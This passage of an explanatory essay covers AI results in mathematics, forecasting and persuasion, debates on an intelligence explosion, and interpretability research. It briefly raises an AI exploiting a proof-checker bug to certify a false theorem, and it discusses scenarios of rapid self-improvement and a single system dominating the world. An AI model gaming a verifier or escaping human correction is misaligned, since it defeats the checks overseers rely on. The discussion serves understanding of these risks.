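On the day of the release, Aaronson raised the more worrying possibility that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit a bug in Lean's kernel to "prove" something false. Such bugs have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Using several kernels largely answers this concern, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs, relative to ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the checks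 on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. People therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

### A human proof on the same day

Within hours of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil (2026) posted a second proof, written for people to read, in *Hurried Announcement*. The draft, by Alessandro Masullo, claimed to prove the generalised hypothesis and was, in Vakil's words, "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, whose judgement Vakil trusted, had studied the argument closely for months and given extensive feedback, and the argument had looked good so far. Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text before announcing the proof.

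The draft ran to 940 pages. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added a note that several people had reported problems found with the help of various AI models, according to Torres. The news agency IANS (2026) reported Vakil as saying that nobody could accept the proof until someone had resolved the problems.

By 30 November, McBurnett writes, a public project of about ninety people and their coding agents had translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many errors of that kind can be repaired. The more serious problem was that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Masullo would have to prove the hypothesis some other way to justify that step, so the draft is not currently a proof.

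An expert had read Masullo's draft carefully and thought well of it, but its argument failed. The Lean proof succeeded, although nobody had read all of its code. Long proofs are hard for people to check even when people wrote them, and feeling able to follow an argument is an unreliable guide to whether it works. Formal checking, with AI doing the translation, took days to find the flaw that experts had missed in months of reading.

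The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 2000. In early December it had not yet decided whether Alpöge's work qualified. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the institute's president said it drew up the rules "in a pre-AI era".

### OpenAI's 372 results

The Riemann proof took an expert many weeks of work with a model. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI had published several hundred results, most of which needed much less human guidance. Aaronson (2026) counts 372 of them in *The Mathocalypse*. *Quanta Magazine* counted 377 and reported that most came from a single prompt, according to Torres. Humans chose the problems and built the model, but it is otherwise hard to credit these results to a partnership.

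The best known is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 and which concerns the limits of approximation. Suppose a company wants to split its computers into two groups so that as many cables as possible run between the groups. Finding the best split is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. But a fast method from the 1990s finds a split that has, on average, at least about 87.8% as many cables between the groups as the best one. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more than this is NP-hard too, and it implies similar limits for a whole class of problems. OpenAI's paper also proves many of these limits without relying on the conjecture.

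Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In her first reactions, which Aaronson quotes, she said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She also said that it cited earlier work without explaining how it avoided known obstacles, and that many of the citations were irrelevant. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central component achieved, it had to combine claims scattered over the whole paper. The proof depends on a new error-correcting code with a strange recursive construction, which she called "some alien craziness". She still suspects that a proof using a more natural code exists.

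A day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Only some of the results came with Lean certificates. He noted that by November, mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked a certificate but none that had one.

Some results also went against expert opinion. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently, given access to the right table of yes-or-no answers. Most specialists expected the answer to be no, but OpenAI's model proved that it is yes. The proof is limited, because it establishes that a suitable table exists for each operation but gives no efficient way to build it.

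Other results matter almost entirely for the ideas behind them. Since the 1960s, the standard way to compute a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, has taken about n log n steps for n numbers. OpenAI's model reduced this to about n (log n)^0.9999999999999, although Aaronson does not vouch for the exact number of nines. The improvement is less than one part in a trillion for any input a computer could store, so it won't make Fourier transforms faster in practice. The result is valuable because it shows that fewer than about n log n steps are possible, and people benefit fully only if they learn how the model achieved this.

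### Is an unintelligible proof a proof?

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) had warned about this loss a few weeks earlier. His example was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing liquid always have smooth solutions or can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. Engineers don't need the answer, since they already simulate fluids well and know from experience where the simulations fail. Mathematicians wanted the problem solved mainly because the attempt was likely to produce new methods. Tao feared that a solution generated mostly by AI would "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. Five days later OpenAI announced such a solution. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the episode, compared it to Garry Kasparov's defeat by the chess computer Deep Blue.

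OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof of the result, but according to Torres, Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues showed that the two do not correspond. An AI system translating a written argument into Lean may prove the same theorem in a different way. Lean's kernel then certifies the theorem and the Lean argument, but the written argument may still contain gaps. A student who reads the written proof to learn why the theorem is true could be learning an argument that nobody has checked.

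The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof should be something people can share, follow and learn from, and that the AI "proofs" do not qualify. In their view, a mathematical proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem that a mathematician can, in principle, check without having to trust anyone else. If nobody can follow a proof, even mathematicians have to trust the machine that the theorem is true.

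De Toffoli and Duede also question the usual account of why ordinary proofs are trustworthy. Published proofs leave out steps, assume background knowledge and often contain small mistakes. On the usual account, they still work because somebody could expand them into complete formal proofs, so the formal version is the ideal and the readable one abbreviates it. The philosophers think the flood of AI formalisations might lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from proofs and adopt a different ideal.

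Anyone can open the Lean code at any line and check that the step is valid. But a reader who spent ten seconds on each of its 17.4 million lines would need five and a half years without sleep, and would probably still not know why the theorem was true. The difference from ordinary mathematics is partly one of degree. Mathematicians already trust each other's work outside their own specialities, as the two philosophers acknowledge, and few people have personally checked everything that a long modern proof relies on.

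They are right that something important is missing, but the word "proof" is a poor way to mark it. Masullo's draft could be understood and shared but did not establish its conclusion, while Alpöge's code does. Refusing to call the code a proof would not make the hypothesis any less certain, and other mathematicians can now safely build on it. Buzzard described what is missing more exactly in remarks that McBurnett quotes: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". On 20 November, people knew that the theorem was true but not why.

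### How much understanding people can recover

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, which appeared on the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down in finite time. Three mathematicians had written it in readable form with heavy AI assistance, and had also formalised it in Lean. A readable but incomplete argument about the Navier–Stokes equations came second, and the Riemann proof, which existed only as code, came last. Heavy use of AI therefore doesn't by itself make a result unintelligible, and much depends on whether somebody explains it.

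Tao thinks mathematics should give more credit for that work. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he proposed putting less emphasis on being the first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", as McBurnett reports. Digestion includes explaining, refereeing and publishing a proof. He thinks the most valuable part is finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". Journals, prizes and careers developed when proofs were scarce, and Tao expects proofs to become abundant.

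His own treatment of the Jacobian conjecture is an example. The conjecture is about maps built from polynomials, such as the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. For this map the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map undoes the first. Refuting it requires a map with such a determinant that sends two different points to the same place, since nothing can undo a map that does this.

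By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. A computer can check it almost instantly by computing the determinant and evaluating the map, but it is not clear from the formulas alone where they came from. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao noted that it was unlikely to have been found by brute force, and he worked out a way for people to make sense of it. This is a favourable case for human understanding, because a counterexample is small enough for one good mathematician to analyse.

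The Riemann proof is a much harder test, and progress on it was quicker than many expected. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a new Lean proof of the same theorems. According to Rubinstein, the compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and an edition meant for readers has about 300,000. Six kernels accepted the compact edition. At ten seconds a line, a person could read the compact edition in about five working weeks, although each line of shorter code usually contains more.

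Explanations in ordinary mathematical language are further behind. Rubinstein directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a 265-page guide, which he describes as a working draft. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the hard estimate and reduces that estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. McBurnett writes that Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it still assumes. Readers can usefully see from these guides exactly where their understanding stops, but that point comes before the centre of the argument.

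Within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to many related number systems, assuming three published theorems. Handling new cases is a good sign of understanding, but it is less clear whose understanding this was, since AI did much of the work on the follow-ups. Tao calls AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed", because models tend to dwell on trivial points and rush through the interesting ones. Aaronson expects people to take years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

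Chess provides better evidence that people can learn from a machine that has surpassed them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network for ideas that human players lacked. They compared the network's internal activity along lines of play it chose with its activity along lines it rejected, and treated each direction in that activity that consistently distinguished the two as a candidate concept.

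They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the program on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To make sure it was new, they discarded any concept that patterns from human games could express just as well.

Four leading grandmasters took part in the final experiment. Each first solved a set of positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in them, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new positions than on the first set. With only four players, practice or slightly easier positions could account for some of the gain. The players also received examples without verbal explanations, so the experiment shows that people can learn a machine's concept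 well enough to use it, but not that they can state it.

It took a team of researchers and some of the world's best players to do that for a handful of concepts in a game with fixed rules. The same kind of effort may work for mathematics, but the pace is a problem. If a hundred teams each needed a year to understand one result, OpenAI's October release alone would keep them busy for almost four years. People can come to understand some results while the number they don't understand grows each month.

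### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do much better than trained people, especially teams, at political forecasting and persuasion. These tasks test their view better than mathematics does because they involve chance, other people and incomplete information.

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. Averaging over many questions rewards people who are accurate and honest about their uncertainty.

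ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026 the best AI systems matched them. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected to the comparison. The human scores date from 2024, so the superforecasters and the latest models answered different questions, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone. AI systems could also copy prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events, in which case their scores would reflect the traders' judgement.

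The point about working alone matters most for the prediction, which was chiefly about teams. ForecastBench's human score is the median of the superforecasters' forecasts, so it already benefits from pooling. But people who work largely alone cannot share evidence or challenge one another's reasoning, so the tie does not show how AI would fare against a team that confers. The complaint about copied prices is less useful as a defence of human forecasters, since a person with an internet connection can copy a price too. It does weaken the claim that the models had matched human judgement with judgement of their own.

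Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a fairer contest, in which professionals and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' pooled forecast clearly beat that of the best bots. That summer, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in an open Metaculus tournament with hundreds of human entrants. Both results are more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since, so they are weak evidence of who would win today.

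The forecasting prediction still holds as worded, because matching human teams is not outperforming them, and nobody has shown that AI beats a current team whose members can confer and use simple tools. But if human teams are already near the limit of what anyone can predict, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, AI scores should level off soon after matching those of the best teams. A clear AI win against such teams in a live contest would be strong evidence against their view.

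### Persuasion

The other task was persuading people to act against their own interests. The largest relevant experiment is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

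When the researchers also held the AI to human speed and human message length, it only tied with the experts. Suppose a debater can type 400 words in ten minutes and a model can produce 4,000. The model can answer every objection and support each answer with evidence, while the debater has to choose one or two points. The tie suggests that the AI's advantage came largely from writing more in the same time, and little from a deeper understanding of what persuades people. In Bostrom's terms, that advantage is closer to speed superintelligence than to quality superintelligence.

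This helps explain where the advantage comes from, but the advantage is still real, because nobody outside an experiment will slow a chatbot down to human typing speed. A campaign could also run a million conversations at once, which no team of canvassers could do.

The study tests the prediction only in part, because people can change their opinion without acting on it. Donating is an action and costs the donor money, but people who give to charity usually want the charity to succeed, so giving need not go against their interests. A closer test would compare AI with skilled human fraudsters at getting people to hand over a password or buy something worthless. Researchers could run a harmless version with fake accounts and play money, but the stakes would then be too low to settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a comparison in which the human persuaders also have AI tools.

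Their prediction about persuasion therefore remains largely untested as worded, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker than it did in 2025. They expected trained people to be hard to beat at tasks like this one, and champion debaters are about as well trained as people can be.

### What these tasks have in common

AI has done best where people or programs can score an attempt quickly. A Lean kernel accepts or rejects a proof, a chess game ends in a win, loss or draw, a hacking attempt gets in or fails, and a survey records a change of opinion within minutes. Quick scoring lets developers train a system on enormous numbers of attempts, and it lets the system discard its failures before anyone sees them. Forecasts take longer to score, although the past supplies plenty of data to learn from. AI's lead over people is least established in forecasting, which fits this pattern.

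Much of what institutions do lacks this feature. A hospital that reorganises its wards may wait years to learn whether patients do better, and even then cannot be sure the reorganisation was the reason. Negotiating a treaty, running a company through a recession and rebuilding a city after a flood all happen under conditions that never quite recur, and the people involved disagree about what would count as success. None of these experiments tested AI against an organisation at such work. People also set the goals in every case described here. Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis, and the conjectures on OpenAI's list came from decades of human mathematics.

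The kernel also lets mathematicians accept a theorem from a system they neither understand nor trust, because the theorem's correctness does not depend on the system's honesty or competence. No equivalent check exists for an economic policy or a battle plan. If an AI system proposes one that nobody understands, the people responsible have to reject it, wait until they understand it, or trust the system.

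## Could AI go far beyond human ability, and how fast?

An AI system that beats people at some tasks might still level off not far above them. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument against this in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow.

I. J. Good gave the argument its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention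 people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it (a condition included in a book excerpt on Bookmate).

Good compares the machine with "any man", but designing an AI system takes thousands of people. His argument therefore works only if the machine, or a population of its copies, surpasses the organisations that build AI.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more exact. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

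1. People will eventually build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that no war, ban or lack of will stops people or machines from building what they could. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to imitate closely. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should produce it faster.

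The second premise depends on how people create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, and neither is copying a brain, since a more exact copy is no cleverer. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The premise has held up well so far, since developers have kept getting better models by scaling up much the same method.

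The third premise is Good's argument, and it relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle within AI itself, though he thought a deliberate decision not to build such systems was a more likely obstacle.

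He also showed that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It could use programming ability instead, if better programmers can create still better programmers. Other abilities would then grow only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability, and that correlation seems more likely for scientific ability than for wisdom.

### A simple growth model

Economists have a standard equation for research in which ideas get harder to find. Applied to AI, it says that capability A grows at the rate

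dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

where E is research effort and c is a constant. The number λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

Human researchers do not multiply when AI improves, but AI researchers would. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the usual way to model this. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A measures how much work each chip yields. Then E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes, with a new constant k,

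dA/dt = k · A^(1+λ−β)

The time it takes to go from A to 2A is then proportional to A^(β−λ), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the outcome depends entirely on β:

| β | First four doublings, in months | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | about 40 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
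| 2 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 1,000 years |

When β is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a total of 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, at which point A is infinite in the model. When β is 2, AI still improves itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

### Why the model breaks before infinity

Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. A well-known model from 1960 fitted a similar curve to past population growth and predicted an infinite human population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the curve stopped fitting. A formula of this kind can describe a process well until something it leaves out begins to matter.

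Ord points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI improves in generations, and people or AI systems must design, train and test each new model before it can help with the next. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can be completed before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Capability could become infinite only if the generation time shrank towards zero fast enough, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

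This removes the infinity but not necessarily the danger. If β is 0.5, each generation doubles capability, and no generation can take less than three months, then the first five doublings go ahead as before and every later one takes three months. A thousandfold gain then takes about 49 months instead of 40.

Ord thinks a likely course is that growth speeds up as machines take over the work, settles at a fast but steady exponential rate once generations cannot get any shorter, and finally levels off. It might level off at the limits of what any mind can do, or much earlier because of limits in neural network design, chips or training data. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence. The mathematical results of 2026 support him in one field, since they went beyond what the whole profession had managed. They do not show how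 much higher the upper limit is, or whether other fields have as much room for improvement.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence but doubts that very fast growth would follow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it. Chalmers, for instance, supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single moment early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it reflects a talent for design that many equally intelligent people lacked.

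His main evidence is that research usually gets harder. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, but the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

The figures for chips weaken the explosion argument less than they seem to. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of about 3 million. With λ = 1, the growth equation fits both numbers if 3,000,000^β = 18, so β is about 0.2, far below the threshold of 1. Ideas can get much harder to find without preventing an explosion, as long as each improvement also supplies more researchers, which better chips never did when the researchers were human.

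This calculation does not answer Thorstad's further objection that growth in computing power need not bring proportional growth in intelligence. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Ord points out that this depends partly on the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one, so Thorstad can reasonably ask which measure of intelligence is supposed to explode, and why a high score on it would let a machine design better machines.

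He also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If AI speeds up nine tenths of a job without limit but doesn't speed up the rest, the whole job can go at most ten times faster. Because of this rule, known in computing as Amdahl's law, it matters which parts of AI research still depend on people or slow experiments.

### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives the most detailed public figures on AI's role in building AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems. Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic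 also thinks is somewhat high.

Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. In May 2025 the best model made it run three times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer one made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

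In another experiment, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

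Choosing what to do next is harder for the models. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done. A separate copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion to be better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. People still had a clear advantage in judgement that spring, although developers have since released stronger models.

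Almost all of this evidence comes from a company with an interest in the result. Outsiders have little to compare it with, because the automation is happening "almost entirely behind closed doors", as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted.

### Computing power, experiments and data

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) of the research organisation GovAI tries to work out whether current trends are fast enough for an intelligence explosion. He criticises the simple growth model because it implies that enough first-year students could replace one brilliant researcher. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each chip. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress,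 and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates a rate of return for both capability and efficiency, which must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and no extra researchers. The return on capability is about 3.5, with a 95% range from 0.6 to 8.2. The return on efficiency is only 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.5. He also ran simulations that varied each input at random to reflect its uncertainty, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them.

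Even an explosion could be slow. In the simple model with λ = 1, a return of 1.07 means β is about 0.93, so each doubling takes 96% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold gain takes about eight years, compared with ten under exponential growth.

AI researchers are similarly undecided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that included a version of Good's argument, in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years once AI does nearly all research. The median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that this argument is broadly correct, and answers had been similar since 2016.

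Tadepalli's 49% leaves out two possible bottlenecks, the computing power needed to train new models and the computing power needed for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that experiments took up most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to run, AI that made all the other work instantaneous would only double the project's speed. Better algorithms could reduce the computing power that experiments need, but researchers can judge some methods only by testing them in large models.

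Data may be a bottleneck too. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord warns that performance may level off where no such check exists. AI could then become very efficient at programming and mathematics but still be worse than people at running a hospital.

### Newport and Chiang

The computer scientist Cal Newport writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that simply making language models larger will not be nearly enough. He calls self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without dealing with technical details.

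The last charge is now weaker. Anthropic's measurements and Tadepalli's estimates provide technical details, including evidence both for and against an explosion. The mathematical results are relevant to Newport's doubts about language models because systems built on these models have now surpassed specialists in at least one demanding field. But mathematics has proof checkers, so it is unclear whether such systems can get as far in work that nobody can score quickly.

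Newport is right that nobody has a design for superintelligence. But this is a weaker objection to machine learning than it would be to a new kind of bridge, which engineers have to design before they build. Machine learning developers set up a training process and discover afterwards what the system can do. This process has produced systems that prove famous conjectures, though nobody had a design for such a machine.

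In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang questions whether AI could improve its own intelligence. He asks what self-improvement would look like in people, using IQ as the single measure that intelligence-explosion arguments assume. Very intelligent people have no known way to make themselves or anyone else much more intelligent. Chiang compares Good's reasoning to the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the definition of God. According to The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*, Chiang also doubts that anyone can keep optimising a system for every possible situation at once.

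The comparison with IQ is limited because AI systems already rewrite the code that trains other AI systems, while nobody can edit a brain and test the result within hours. The objection about generality is harder to answer, since the clearest recent gains are in tasks with a definite score.

*Until Its Time Comes* quotes Chiang's claim that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation rather than of individuals. This fits the evidence that inventions come from large, connected populations. It is a reason to doubt that a lone machine could achieve recursive self-improvement by rewriting itself, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a company running thousands of AI agents could, because the agents are also a population and can draw on everything civilisation has published.

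### A large lead or a sudden one

The claim that AI is a distinct kind of risk depends on AI ending up far ahead of people, but not on it getting there suddenly. In the growth model with β = 2, there is no explosion. Capability rises by the same amount each year, and after twenty years it is 21 times its starting level. Whether that is a decisive lead depends on what A measures, but slow growth alone does not prevent one. Only a ceiling near human ability or a decision to stop would do that.

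Thorstad's argument therefore weakens one scenario more than it weakens the general claim. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that superintelligence might emerge so fast that a single system could dominate the world before anyone responded. Thorstad points out that slower growth gives rival projects time to catch up and everyone else time to learn. He adds that anyone who gives up the fast scenario has to explain in much more detail how AI could cause a catastrophe, since that depends on an AI's power as well as its ability.

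Speed matters because correcting mistakes takes time. Suppose a company releases a new generation of AI every six months, and a government needs two years to investigate an accident and write a rule. Four generations appear before the rule takes effect. If AI makes the company's research ten times faster, a new generation arrives about every 18 days, and 40 appear in the same two years. Ord stresses that even a tenfold speed-up like this, without an intelligence explosion, would be dangerous.

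He expects faster AI research to speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction. Larger jumps between releases would also give people less chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful systems. AI could offset some of this by helping with safety research and checking other AI. But Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, and warns that rare faults in today's models could compound as those models build their successors.

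## How well do people understand the AI systems they build?

If today's models pass rare faults on to the systems they help to build, people can correct those faults only if they can find them. Their chances depend on how well they understand a model, and there are four different things to understand:

- the training procedure, meaning the steps that produce the model
- the internal computation, meaning how billions of weights turn an input into an output
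- the model's behaviour in situations that differ from its training and tests
- the reasons for a particular output, such as why a model recommended one treatment to one patient

People understand the training procedure well, since they wrote it and can explain what each step does. They can also predict some of its results. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. The loss is the easiest result to forecast, but it measures only the model's average error in predicting a vast amount of text. Nobody can tell from a drop in loss from 2.0 to 1.8 whether a model will be able to write a sonnet or break into a server.

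People's knowledge of the computation inside AI models is much less complete. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Interpretability researchers are trying to understand this computation.

### How researchers find features

Researchers can record the output of every neuron, the basic unit of a network's arithmetic, for any input. These outputs are hard to interpret because single neurons often respond to several things that seem unrelated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons.

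Suppose a network has two neurons but has to represent three concepts. Text about dogs gives the readings (1, 0), text about rivers gives (−0.5, 0.87) and text about taxes gives (−0.5, −0.87). Rivers and taxes give the same reading on the first neuron, so that neuron alone can't distinguish them. Someone who knows all three patterns can tell them apart using both readings, as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

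In a real model nobody knows the patterns in advance, so researchers train a second network to find them. It tries to write each list of neuron readings x as a sum of a few patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f measures how active that pattern is on the current input. Training penalises the second network for inaccurate sums and for using many patterns at once, so almost every f is zero on any given input. Researchers call these patterns features. To find out what a feature represents, they read the passages in which it is most active, or have an AI system read them.

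Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that his company found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them represented hedging or hesitating. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3% of them.

### From Dallas to Austin

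Researchers need to know how a model's features work together, as well as what they are. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In one case they gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

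The method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out in a companion paper, has five steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons, made of features that people can interpret more easily. This one had 30 million.
2. Run the prompt, and add a correction wherever the replacement's results differ from the original's. Copy the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without trying to explain them.
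3. Calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers every later feature and the final answer. If a feature has an activity of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to another feature, its contribution is 2.
4. Remove the features that contribute little, label the others and group those with similar meanings. The result is a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.
5. Go back to the original model, change a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

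In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Some shortcut reasoning ran alongside these two steps.

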